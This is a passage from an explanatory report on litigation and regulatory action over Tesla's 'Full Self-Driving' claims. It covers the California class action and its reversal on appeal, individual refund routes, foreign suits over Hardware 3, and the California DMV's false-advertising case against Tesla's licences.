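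LoSavio's lawyers had asked Lin to exclude the table, but she admitted it. She found it consistent with classwide exposure because thousands of people a month appeared to have viewed the Autopilot page and the blog post. The table is equally consistent with very low exposure, so it neither proves nor disproves the inference that careful buyers read the page, and LoSavio had the burden of proof. Asking buyers what they had looked at before ordering would have addressed the question directly, but Goldhaber had not yet surveyed consumers.

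### Materiality and falsity

A statement is material if a reasonable person would give it weight in deciding whether to buy. Goldhaber thought the Hardware Statement was material because it was clear, came from Tesla and its chief executive, and concerned the package's main purpose. Lin accepted his opinion although he had no survey and relied on his 47 years of marketing experience and his review of the materials. A handful of customers had testified that they took the claim as sales talk, but this did not persuade her, because the test is how a reasonable buyer would have understood it.

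Lin excluded people who had bought only EAP. Goldhaber had treated EAP and FSD together and had not explained why someone paying for automatic parking or Summon, which did not depend on full self-driving, would care whether the car could one day drive itself everywhere. LoSavio had bought both packages, so he stayed in the class, but its refund claim covered only what members had paid for FSD, not the $5,000 he had spent on EAP.

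Tesla argued that the cars differed too much for a single trial to decide whether its statement was false. The class period ran from Hardware 2 to Hardware 4, which had different computers and cameras, so a jury might find the statement false for one generation and true for another. LoSavio's engineering expert, Vince Socci, replied that all the cars shared certain limits, especially sensors that performed poorly in bad weather. None had the combination of sensors he considered necessary for a high level of autonomy, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Socci also pointed out that Tesla had not shown any of its cars driving a long distance by itself and had not obtained the approvals California requires for testing without a driver. Tesla did not submit an expert to dispute that all the cars shared these limits.

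That was enough to make falsity a common question, but a jury could still have answered it in Tesla's favour. The weather argument is strongest against Musk's statement in October 2016, when he promised hardware for Level 5, the level with no limits on conditions. The website promised "full self-driving capability" without giving a level, and a Level 4 car may be designed to operate only in good weather. The jury would have had to decide whether a reasonable buyer understood Tesla to mean Level 4 or Level 5.

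### What a refund would have been

LoSavio also had to show that the court could calculate compensation for everyone by one method, and that the method measured only the harm caused by the false statement. California's formula for restitution is simple:

refund = price paid − value of what the buyer received

LoSavio's side argued that Tesla had delivered nothing that anyone could plausibly market as a safe and reliable self-driving feature, and that the software was therefore worth nothing and he should get back the full $3,000. Tesla disputed that valuation. If a jury decided that the software was worth $1,000, he would get $2,000. If it decided on $3,000 or more, he would get nothing.

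Tesla changed the price of FSD so often that the same finding about value could lead to very different refunds. The values in this table are invented to show the effect, except for $8,000, which Tesla charged in 2024.

| Value of the software received | Refund to a buyer who paid $3,000 | Refund to a buyer who paid $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| $3,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
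| $8,000 | $0 | $7,000 |

Early buyers like LoSavio therefore depended most on a low valuation. They also had the best argument for one, since they had bought EAP's parking and highway features separately and waited years for any street-driving software. Buyers from 2019 on received the EAP features as part of FSD, so to recover everything they had paid, they would have had to persuade a jury that even automatic parking was worth nothing to them.

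LoSavio's lawyers also argued that buyers should get a full refund if they would have paid nothing had they known the truth, which would avoid the need to value the software. Federal courts apply that rule in cases brought under the Federal Trade Commission's statute, but most district courts in the region deduct the value received when they apply California's consumer laws. Lin did not choose between the two approaches. The dispute over value was mainly about whether the hardware was adequate, which was a common question under either approach.

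### Late claims and future advertising

Tesla said that thousands of class members had waited too long to sue and that the court would have to examine each one's excuse. Everyone in the Pre-Arbitration Class had bought more than five years before the September 2022 suits, and the longest time limit on LoSavio's claims was four years, so the whole class needed an exception.

Two exceptions were still available. Under the delayed discovery rule, the time limit starts to run only when the buyer has, or should have, reason to suspect a wrong. Equitable estoppel prevents a defendant from relying on the time limit if its own conduct led people to put off suing. Lin thought both depended mainly on what Tesla had told the public. She could ask a jury to decide once, for everybody, whether the caveat on the Autopilot page had lulled buyers into waiting for a regulatory approval that, on LoSavio's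 evidence, Tesla had never sought. Any individual differences could wait until the damages stage.

Her answer also dealt with Tesla's objection that LoSavio's late claim and "idiosyncratic diligence" in looking into the matter made him a poor representative of other buyers. But most of them had the same problem with the deadline, which made him more typical. A single ruling against him on this point could therefore have defeated nearly all the early buyers.

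For the injunction class, LoSavio also had to answer Tesla's earlier objection to his standing. He said he would be interested in buying Tesla's technology again if he could trust the company's statements, but that for now he could not. Ninth Circuit precedent accepts that as a continuing injury. Lin limited the class to people in the same position, since people no longer interested in FSD would not benefit from an order about future advertising. Tesla objected that membership would depend on each person's state of mind, but Lin agreed with the courts that allow this when a class seeks only an injunction.

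The order LoSavio wanted would have barred Tesla from saying that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving until they could drive themselves. Tesla said he had not shown that it was still making the claim. Lin replied that a company can't end such a case merely by stopping, and that Tesla had not ruled out that it or Musk would repeat the claim. Tesla had taken the sentence off its website in 2024, which limited the period for which it might owe refunds but did not remove the risk of a permanent ban.

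### The appeal

A company that loses a class certification ruling normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal, and by then it may have settled. Rule 23(f) lets an appeals court hear the appeal earlier. The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear Tesla's appeal, and Lin paused the case on 5 January 2026, according to Mealey's *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026).

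Tesla had no automatic advantage on appeal. The Ninth Circuit reviews certification orders for abuse of discretion and does not simply substitute its own view of the evidence, as it repeated in a separate class action against Ford (Ninth Circuit, 2026). But a judge who applies the wrong legal standard has abused that discretion, so the appeal depended largely on how certain buyers' exposure to Tesla's claims had to be.

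Tesla concentrated on that point. Its opening brief of March 2026 argued that LoSavio had too little evidence that purchasers had seen the statement, according to the Mealey's article *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reported that Tesla repeated the argument later in the appeal, saying that nothing proved that all class members had viewed the webpage.

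The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation with about 300,000 direct members, made the fullest public case for reversal in its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 19 March with a supporting brief. The Chamber started from the principle that an advertisement can't harm someone who never saw it. A buyer who hadn't seen the Hardware Statement would lose an individual suit once that came out, and the Chamber argued that a class action can't give the same buyer a right to damages.

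It then set out a stricter test than Lin's. Lin had relied on an "inherently high likelihood" that buyers saw the page, a phrase from *Ehret v. Uber* (2015), which concerned Uber's advertising to passengers. The Chamber replied that California's appeal courts demand "practical inevitability". It added that the judge in *Ehret* had declined to infer that passengers saw statements on Uber's website and blog, because they could book a ride in the app without seeing them.

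The precedents it collected mostly fit that test. Courts had inferred that people saw or heard a claim when it was on the front of a package, in a sales script that staff had to memorise, or on a screen that Facebook advertisers had to use to place an advertisement. They had been unwilling to assume that shoppers read the back of a package, and one court cited evidence that only 11 per cent of consumers had read the back panel of the disputed product. The closest match to Tesla's page was *Sevidal v. Target* (2010). The disputed claim in that case was behind an "Additional Info" link on Target's website, buyers could complete a purchase without clicking it, and the California courts refused to certify a class.

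*Sevidal* is a strong precedent for Tesla, but the comparison has a weakness. Someone paying $10,000 for undelivered software has far more reason to find out what the seller is promising than someone buying an ordinary item from a general retailer, who may well skip the extra details. Lin's inference rested on that difference, and the Chamber's brief does not really address it.

The Chamber's point about Tesla's showrooms is harder to dismiss. A customer could talk to the staff there and order FSD without reading anything online. The Chamber found no evidence that the staff had repeated the Hardware Statement to such customers, and Lin had not separated them from people who bought through the website. The Chamber also objected to how she used the traffic table. She had said that Tesla failed to rebut exposure, but the Chamber argued that LoSavio had never established exposure and that raw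 page views did not separate FSD buyers from curious visitors.

The Chamber accepted that nobody knew how many buyers had missed the statement. Ninth Circuit law allows a class to include more than a trivial number of such uninjured buyers if the court can remove them later without letting individual questions dominate the case. Lin had not explained how she would remove them. The obvious method, asking each member what they remembered reading up to nine years earlier, would have raised the individual questions that Rule 23 is meant to limit.

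The Chamber also warned that unexposed members would stay in the case until it ended and add to the pressure on companies to settle. Another Ninth Circuit ruling from 2026 weakens the first part of that warning. In *Healy v. Milliman*, which Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* summarises, the court held that class members must show before trial that they suffered an injury, no later than the stage when a judge can decide the case on written evidence. The law firm also describes a case in which its client, the maker of Folgers coffee, defeated a class even though the label was the same for everyone. Even when all buyers encounter the same statement, there can be individual questions about how they understood it and whether it affected them.

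LoSavio's side filed its answer on 13 April. It argued that a court could infer from the evidence that class members had seen the statement and that it would have mattered to a reasonable buyer, according to Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026). It also called Tesla's advertising pervasive and misleading, according to Chiem's *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class* (2026). The claim that the advertising was pervasive is important because sufficiently pervasive advertising can support an inference that every class member saw it, even without a label or a compulsory screen.

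### The reversal of October 2026

Circuit Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress ruled for Tesla on 16 October 2026 in *LoSavio v. Tesla*, No. 25-7927. They held that what buyers had seen before paying raised too many individual questions. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the ruling reversed certification of both damages classes and the injunction class. Buyers did not have to visit the Autopilot page to complete a purchase, so LoSavio could not show that every member had seen the statement. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* gives the same ground.

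Under that reasoning, Lin's comparison with packaging fails. A shopper who picks up a box has its front label in view, but an FSD buyer could order without opening the Autopilot page. Tesla's direct sales gave its customers one main written source, which made it easier to establish what the company had told them but did not show who had read it.

The ruling left LoSavio free to pursue his own claim before Lin, and it did not decide whether Tesla's statements about its hardware were true. His lawyers said that the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here", including how important the Hardware Statement was to Tesla's marketing, Claims Journal reported.

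The decision was an unpublished memorandum, so under the Ninth Circuit's rules it does not bind courts in other cases. Ehsan still expects similar trouble for any class claim based on a web page that buyers had to seek out. That seems right, because *Mazza* and other published decisions already make such claims difficult, and companies will probably cite the Tesla ruling as an example.

The money at stake was probably modest for Tesla. Ehsan notes that nobody has disclosed the potential damages, but FSD's prices indicate their scale. Refunding a thousand members in full would have cost $3 million if each had paid $3,000, and $15 million if each had paid the top price of $15,000. Interest and punitive damages could have raised the total, but Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion on the day of the ruling, and the arbitration agreement had already kept most buyers out of court. The proposed ban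 on the Hardware Statement may have mattered more to the company, because it would have restricted what Tesla could say to every future customer.

Buyers can still sue one at a time, though few will pay a lawyer to recover the price of a software package. LoSavio could also seek a narrower class of people who can show that they saw the statement, perhaps starting with the newsletter that Tesla sent to owners and prospective buyers in November 2016. The Ninth Circuit has approved a class of life insurance customers limited to those who received a particular handout before they applied, and a mailing list might be used to define the class here in the same way. That class would leave out anyone who bought before the newsletter or never received it, and Tesla could still argue that many recipients had not opened it.

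Another group of buyers had already sued when the panel ruled. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in the same federal district on 4 June, as a case related to LoSavio's, repeats the allegation about the hardware. It also alleges that Tesla deceived consumers by marketing driver assistance as autonomous technology under the names "Autopilot", "Enhanced Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A claim about the name could avoid much of the exposure problem, since a customer who never opened the Autopilot page still had to choose a product called Full Self-Driving. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the name itself misled reasonable buyers despite Tesla's warnings, and most of Tesla's customers would still face the arbitration clause.

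In late October LoSavio's side asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, they want the court to clarify the standard for certifying class actions over deceptive advertising and to let their claims proceed as a class action. Appeals courts grant few such requests, and the judges may see less need to correct a memorandum that binds nobody else. But Lin and the Chamber each found support in earlier decisions for a very different standard of proof, and companies that advertise mainly on their own websites have an interest in knowing which one applies.

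## Other routes to a refund: older cars, arbitration and suits abroad

Most people who paid for FSD were not part of Thomas LoSavio's case, because they lived outside California or had accepted Tesla's arbitration agreement. An American buyer who wants a refund can wait for Tesla to offer something, take the company to arbitration or sue in small claims court. Buyers in several other countries have sued as groups. Owners of cars with Hardware 3, the computer and cameras that Tesla fitted from about 2019 to 2023, have the best evidence, because Musk has said publicly that this equipment can't drive a car unsupervised.

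### What Musk conceded about Hardware 3

On 29 March 2019 Musk wrote on Twitter that everyone who had bought FSD would get the new Hardware 3 computer free. He added in the post, which Teslarati reprinted, that the cars' sensors and wiring could stay as they were. Owners of older cars had no reason to expect a second replacement.

Musk conceded in January 2025 that these computers would need upgrading too, according to The Deep Dive and Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration*. Judge Lin's certification order dates the admission to 2024, probably because Musk made it on an earnings call about the last quarter of that year. Six months after the call, Tesla still had not given owners a plan for the work.

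Musk was blunter on the call of 22 April 2026. "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD," he said, according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. Running a large neural network means fetching its stored values again and again, so slow memory leaves even a fast processor idle much of the time. Musk said Hardware 3 had one eighth the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4, which Tesla also calls AI4. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that the admission covered millions of cars.

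At Tesla's shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026, Musk repeated the ratio but explained it differently. Tesla had designed the older chip to have about a third of the newer one's bandwidth, he said, but a fault in its network controller had cut this to an eighth. He attributed the fault to another company's design and said it was "like" a hardware defect, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes a second for each Hardware 3 chip and 224 for AI4, which gives:

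planned gap: 224 ÷ 68 ≈ 3.3

actual Hardware 3 bandwidth, on Musk's ratio: 224 ÷ 8 = 28 gigabytes a second

share of the published figure: 28 ÷ 68 ≈ 41 per cent

Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the fault, and that date could matter a good deal in court. Tesla was wrong to say that these cars had all the hardware they needed, whatever the cause, but a fraud claim also requires proof that Tesla knew the claim was false. In April Musk said "we did think at one point" that Hardware 3 would be capable. That would be a defence to fraud if Tesla had underestimated how much computing the task required, but a much weaker one against a buyer who paid after Tesla's engineers had found a chip running at less than half its published speed. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) also suggests that the law may treat a hardware defect differently from a miscalculation.

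### What Tesla has offered

On the April call Musk said that people who had bought FSD with Hardware 3 could trade in their car at a discount for one with AI4, or Tesla would replace the computer in their existing car. Tesla would also have to replace the cameras, despite what Musk had written about sensors in 2019. He said service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would need "micro-factories" in major metropolitan areas. He gave no figure for the discount or date for the replacements, and did not say whether they would be free. Ashok Elluswamy added that Hardware 3 cars would get a reduced version of the current software, V14, by the end of June.

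So far only the software has arrived. Hardware 3 cars now run a version called v14 Lite and AI4 cars run v15. Both versions still need a driver watching.

*Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, reports that Tesla gave no timetable or commitment for the replacement plan on its July 2026 earnings call, and that Musk pointed to computers still in development rather than to Hardware 4. Before the October call, shareholders holding about 653,000 shares backed a question asking when owners would know whether they could upgrade for free. The question ranked fifth, but Tesla skipped it and answered others with less support, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). No analyst raised the subject either.

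In December Musk told shareholders that Hardware 3 owners could move their FSD package to a new Tesla and would get a discount on the car. He gave no amount or start date and announced no replacement programme. WinFuture reports that Tesla had also cancelled AI4.5, the chip that had seemed most likely to go into older cars. *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026) reports that two days later Tesla still stated on its website that FSD transfers had ended on 31 March.

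Only an owner willing to buy another Tesla can benefit from this offer. Since new customers can get FSD only by subscription, the transfer saves the owner $99 a month at the last announced American price:

$10,000 ÷ $99 ≈ 101 months

Someone who paid $10,000 for FSD would therefore have to keep the new car for more than eight years to save that much in subscription fees. The discount on the car could improve the deal, but Tesla hasn't said how large it would be. The new car would also still need a driver's supervision when delivered.

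About 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars bought FSD, according to an estimate that WinFuture cites. The American price ranged from $5,000 to $15,000 while Tesla was fitting that hardware, so refunding everyone at those prices would cost between $1.5 billion and $4.5 billion. This range is rough because prices differed abroad and some owners have sold their cars. The expense helps explain why Tesla prefers a remedy that brings in a new sale.

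### Arbitration, one buyer at a time

American courts have continued to enforce Tesla's arbitration clause since Judge Gilliam did so in 2023. In June 2025, a state judge in Orange County, California, sent Hugo Jarquin, who had bought a Model Y in 2023, to arbitration even though he had invoked consumer protection law (Daily Journal, *Court rules Tesla arbitration agreement valid despite consumer protection claims*, 2025).

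The best-documented award went to Marc Dobin, a lawyer with long experience of arbitration. He and his wife paid $10,000 for FSD on a 2021 Model Y, hoping it would keep her mobile as her motor skills declined. They could not switch the software on because Tesla was then limiting the test version to drivers with a high enough "safety score", a rating of how they drove. Tesla had not mentioned this condition in the contract.

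Almost a year after Dobin filed his claim, the arbitrator held a hearing by video. Tesla sent two lawyers and one witness, a service technician. According to Electrek, the technician admitted that he had not checked what equipment the car had, read its driving logs or spoken to the sales staff. The arbitrator found that FSD was "not functional, operational, or otherwise available" and ordered Tesla to refund the $10,000 plus tax. Tesla also had to pay almost $8,000 in arbitration fees. Jalopnik's *Arbitrations Forged Against Tesla Begin To Prosper* put Dobin's winnings at nearly $18,600, which appears to include those fees. Tesla has paid the award, according to The Deep Dive.

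Jalopnik suggests that the weakness of Hardware 3 contributed to the result. Dobin gave a narrower explanation in a comment under Electrek's article, and his version is safer to rely on because he knew the award at first hand. He wrote that the arbitrator based the award on the safety score, which Tesla had imposed without putting it in the contract. The arbitrator refused to consider documents outside the contract, including Tesla's 24-page description of the score. Dobin thought the award could help others who had paid for FSD and got rid of the car before they met the safety-score requirement for using it. It is less useful to people who bought after Tesla dropped that requirement in November 2022.

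The arbitrator's approach to documents could also hurt other buyers. If only the contract counts, an owner who complains that Tesla failed to deliver may be unable to rely on the Autopilot page or on anything Musk said. A claim for misrepresentation would avoid this problem because it concerns what the seller said before the sale. An individual buyer can testify that they saw the statement and relied on it.

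Dobin did not have to pay a lawyer, but someone who hired one for a year-long dispute over $10,000 could spend much of the refund on fees. Tesla's costs are high too. If each case cost it $8,000 in arbitration fees, a thousand claims would cost $8 million before any refunds. That gives Tesla a financial reason to settle, but it chose to fight Dobin, and other arbitrators do not have to follow his award.

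### Small claims courts

Tesla's contract lets buyers go to small claims court instead of arbitration. The procedure there is simple, and people usually represent themselves. States cap the amount these courts can award, so a buyer who paid $15,000 may not be able to recover all of it.

Ben Gawiser bought a Model 3 in August 2021 and paid $10,000 for FSD. In November 2025 he emailed Tesla asking for a refund and complaining that the car had stopped in the middle of the road and failed to slow for a school zone. When he asked again in January, Tesla told him that his only remedy was to have a service centre check that the system was working properly. He then sued in Travis County, Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters. Filing and serving the suit cost him $72.88, according to Electrek's *This Tesla owner won $10k in court for Tesla's FSD lies*.

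Tesla did not respond. At a video hearing, Gawiser showed how much he had paid and argued that Tesla had not delivered what he had paid for. On 1 April 2026 the court entered judgment for $10,672.88, including tax and court costs. Tesla missed the 22 April deadline to reply and five days later asked for more time, saying it had received no notice of the hearing.

Musk had made his April admission about Hardware 3 on the day of the missed deadline, and Gawiser used it at once. A company that wants to reopen a default judgment in Texas has to show that it has a real defence. Gawiser argued that Tesla could not have one, because its own chief executive had said that cars like Gawiser's could not do what FSD buyers had paid for. By early May the court had not ruled on Tesla's request, and Gawiser had spent another $240 on a writ that would let officers seize and sell Tesla's property to pay him.

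Armstrong's *Tesla Ordered to Upgrade Owner's FSD Computer for Free* reports that Ian Jordan, a Model 3 owner, won a free computer upgrade in a small claims court in Washington. Tesla sent nobody to that hearing either. FSD required at least Hardware 3 at the time, and Tesla may have fitted only that computer, which Musk calls inadequate.

Both owners won because Tesla did not turn up, so neither case shows how a small claims judge would decide a contested claim. We can't calculate a success rate from such stories, because owners who win have more reason to talk to reporters than owners who lose, and arbitrations are private. Electrek knew of a few successful cases in all and called them rare. Gawiser's case still shows that an owner can get a judgment within five months of first asking for a refund, though collecting the money may take longer.

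### A defeat in South Korea

Tesla won the clearest foreign ruling on FSD refunds on 29 October 2026, when the Seoul Central District Court rejected a claim by 88 owners. They had sued in 2024 for full refunds, arguing that Tesla had sold the package in South Korea since about March 2017 without being able to provide it. The court held that Tesla had not broken its contract, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026).

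The owners said they had bought Level 5 automation. The judges found that the FSD option did not promise a car that would drive without human intervention. In their view, Tesla's duty to provide further features depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, and buyers had known that some functions could take a long time to arrive. Tesla had supplied the basic Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot functions, and a recent update had brought traffic-light recognition and city driving to Hardware 3 cars. The court refused to hold Tesla responsible for delays caused by complying with regulations.

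That reasoning works better against a complaint that the feature is late than against one that the car lacks the equipment for it. Regulatory approval will not give a car the memory bandwidth it needs. Lin drew this distinction in California, but she was applying laws on misleading advertising, while the Seoul court decided what the contract required. The Seoul judges counted driver-assistance features as part of what Tesla had promised, so software such as v14 Lite may also help Tesla defend other contract cases, even though the car still needs a driver.

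### Australia and China

*Hansen v. Tesla Motors Australia*, filed in the Federal Court of Australia on 21 February 2025, covers people who bought or leased a Model 3 or Model Y in the country between May 2021 and February 2025. They allege that Tesla marketed the cars as if their hardware could support fully autonomous driving, when it can't support anything close to that. They also allege that the cars brake suddenly for no reason (phantom braking) and fall short of their advertised range. Tesla denies misrepresenting its products, according to Levine's *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025).

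The Australian plaintiffs do not face the obstacle that stopped LoSavio, because a group action in the Federal Court has no separate certification stage and common questions do not have to predominate. The action needs at least seven people with related claims and one substantial issue in common. The judge may still have to consider later what individual buyers saw and lost.

The group includes owners of both Hardware 3 and Hardware 4 cars, so Musk's admission supports the hardware claim for only some of them. Tesla's internal documents could provide some of the missing evidence. At a hearing on 15 May 2026, the two sides argued about how quickly and completely Tesla was handing over these records. The court gave the company until 31 July to finish and scheduled another hearing, not a trial, for 1 September.

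Ten owners in Beijing are asking for much more per person. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026) reported on 1 June that they sought more than 3.95 million yuan (about $583,000) at the first hearing. That averages about 395,000 yuan ($58,000) each, several times the highest American price for FSD. The plaintiffs want refunds plus three times the price of either the software or the whole car. Chinese consumer law allows triple damages only for fraud.

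The owners allege that Tesla concealed hardware defects to persuade them to buy, and that it advertised functions that the cars could not perform and Chinese regulators had not approved. Tesla replied that some features worked fully, others worked in part, and more were in development. That reply does not address the alleged concealment, though it would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about late delivery. Musk's account of the chip fault gives the plaintiffs a specific defect to cite, but they would still have to show that Tesla knew of the fault when they paid. Reuters mentioned no ruling when it described the case in late October.

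### The European claim

European owners of Hardware 3 cars have joined a claim run from the Netherlands. By December 2026 it had about 9,500 verified participants from 42 countries, who were still preparing to sue. They want a refund of what they paid for FSD and compensation for the fall in their cars' value, according to WinFuture. Tesla responded by telling owners to "be patient", Electrek reported.

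Some of these cars are fairly new, because Tesla's German factory fitted Hardware 3 until spring 2024. If Tesla discovered the chip fault after 2019 but before it sold these newer cars, their owners may have better evidence than people who bought in 2019. A claim for lost value could be worth more than an FSD refund, but it is harder to prove because owners would need to separate the hardware's effect on the price of a used Tesla from other causes, including Tesla's price cuts on new cars.

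### What each route requires

| Route | What the buyer must show | What the buyer can get | Position at the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's December 2026 offer | Bought FSD with a Hardware 3 car and is buying a new Tesla | FSD on the new car and a discount of unknown size | No published terms |
| US arbitration | Tesla broke the contract or misled this buyer | A refund or damages; Tesla pays the arbitration fees | Dobin recovered $10,000 plus tax after about a year |
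| US small claims court | The same, under simpler rules | Money up to the state's limit; in some states an order to act | Gawiser won $10,672.88 by default, with payment in dispute |
| South Korean suit | Tesla broke the contract | A full refund | The owners lost |
| Australian class action | Tesla misled buyers about the hardware, braking or range | Damages | Exchange of documents before trial |
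| Beijing suit | Fraud or misleading advertising | A refund and three times the price | First hearing held |
| Dutch-run claim | Not settled until the owners file | They seek the price of FSD and the car's lost value | Not yet filed |

An American with a Hardware 3 car now seems to have a stronger individual claim for misrepresentation than before Musk's admissions. A buyer who read the Hardware Statement before paying can use those admissions as evidence that it was false, and does not have to prove what anyone else read. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would also not require proof that Tesla knew about the chip fault.

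Owners who wait for Tesla's terms risk running out of time, because individual claims have time limits too. The shortest limit that LoSavio faced in California was two years. Musk first said in January 2025 that the owners' computers would need upgrading. If an arbitrator decided that owners should have suspected a problem from then, a two-year limit would run out in January 2027.

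## California's case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars

Tesla needs licences from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to build and sell cars in the state. A company that advertises falsely can lose its licences even if no customer has complained, so the DMV did not need to find a buyer who had read Tesla's website. In December 2025 the DMV ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The federal courts had not decided that question in the buyers' class action. Tesla kept its licences by changing its marketing, and it has asked a court to overturn the ruling.

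### How a licensing agency can police advertising

The DMV had threatened Tesla's manufacturer's and dealer's licences before. In 2015 the state's association of new-car dealers complained about a Tesla promotion that rewarded people for referring customers. In a letter that September, the DMV warned Tesla that repeating the violations could lead to "an administrative accusation being filed against your corporation's manufacturer and dealer licenses", Auto Dealer Today reported. By then the dealers had been reporting Tesla's advertising to the DMV for two years, according to *Calif. DMV Puts Tesla Motors on Notice* (Tucker, 2015).

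An accusation starts a disciplinary case against a licence holder, much as a complaint starts a lawsuit. A DMV official signs it, and the company has 15 days to ask for a hearing. If it doesn't, the DMV can proceed without one. At a hearing, the DMV has to prove its charges before an administrative law judge from the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, without a jury. The judge then writes a proposed decision, which the DMV can adopt or change. The DMV therefore both brings the case and makes the final decision, though the company can challenge that decision in court.

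The DMV relied on four rules about advertising and one that lets it act against a licence. It cited most of them in its *Accusation* (2022), filed against Tesla's dealer licence.

| Rule | What it does | Cited from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Code section 11713(a) | Forbids untrue or misleading statements in a licence holder's advertising | July 2022 |
| Title 13, section 260.00, of the state's regulations | Forbids advertising statements not based on facts | July 2022 |
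| Civil Code section 1770(a)(5) | Forbids presenting goods as having characteristics or uses they lack | July 2022 |
| Vehicle Code section 11705(a)(10) | Lets the DMV suspend or revoke a dealer's licence for such conduct | July 2022 |
| Vehicle Code section 24011.5 | Forbids names and marketing that make a Level 2 feature sound autonomous | November 2023 |

The Civil Code section belongs to the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, one of the statutes the buyers used. A buyer who sues under that act has to show some harm from the deception, but the DMV did not have to show harm or prove that any particular person saw an advertisement or relied on it. It could also challenge the product names directly, whereas Judge Lin's May 2024 ruling had left them largely out of the buyers' case.

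### The accusations of 2022 and 2023

The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021. On 28 July 2022 it filed two accusations, one for each licence. It listed five dates between 28 May 2021 and 12 July 2022 on which it had found misleading material, mainly on Tesla's website, and it objected to four things there.

California's case cited two names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and two descriptions of the technology. The first described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The second, longer description said the owner would get in at home and tell the car where to go, or say nothing and let the car consult their calendar. At the destination, the owner would step out at the entrance, and the car would find a space and park itself.

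The DMV also quoted Tesla's disclaimer that the features available at the time "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". It argued that a disclaimer that contradicts the main claim is itself misleading and "does not cure the violation".

The DMV asked for Tesla's dealer licence to be suspended or revoked, and for restitution to anyone who had lost money, if that could be proved. Its public statement was milder. A spokesperson said that if the DMV won, it would ask that Tesla better educate drivers about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and warn them about the features' limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022).

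The DMV filed its original accusations in July 2022 and an amended version in November 2023. Press reports from the time give the first date, while the DMV's announcements of 2025 and 2026 give the second. In a notice of defence dated 5 December 2023, Tesla (2023) responded to a "First Amended Accusation" and referred separately to the original of July 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* dates the amended filing to 20 November and reports that the DMV had spent the intervening year researching the case.

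Tesla's reaction seems faster or slower depending on the starting date. The DMV's announcements mention the filing of November 2023 and then Tesla's decision in 2024 to replace the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But the state had already called the old name false before that filing, and Tesla kept it for well over a year after the first accusations.

### The 2023 law on naming driver-assistance features

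The main addition in the amended accusation was a charge under section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, which did not exist when the DMV first filed. Senate Bill 1398, by the Democratic state senator Lena Gonzalez, added the section and took effect on 1 January 2023. The section covers "partial driving automation", SAE's term for Level 2.

California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* has two parts. The first requires a manufacturer or dealer to give the buyer of a new car with a Level 2 feature a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes what it can and cannot do. The same duty applies when a software update adds such a feature, which matters for Tesla because it updates its cars wirelessly. The second part bars a company from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous.

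Gonzalez wanted to stop people from mistaking functions similar to cruise control for full autonomy, according to Foley & Lardner's *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that people across the country worried that existing rules did not protect consumers well enough and that manufacturers were describing their cars deceptively. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0. In June 2022, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* summarised a version that regulated how companies featured or described the technology in written marketing. The enacted law also expressly covers what companies name the technology.

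Under the older rules, the DMV had to show that a brand name was a factual statement. In 2022 it argued that Tesla's labels did more than identify products, because they represented that the cars would operate autonomously. Section 24011.5 removed that requirement, so the name only has to mislead a reasonable person.

But the new law, SB 1398, could not apply to the advertisements listed in 2022, because they all predated it. The DMV still needed the older rules for those. SB 1398 probably made the case easier to argue, but the DMV had already been willing to bring it under the older rules alone.

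### Years of official silence

Tesla argued in its notice of defence that it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval". It said the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had been in regular contact with the company about both. According to Tesla, the DMV had also investigated the company's advertising once in 2014 and twice in 2017, and had taken no action.

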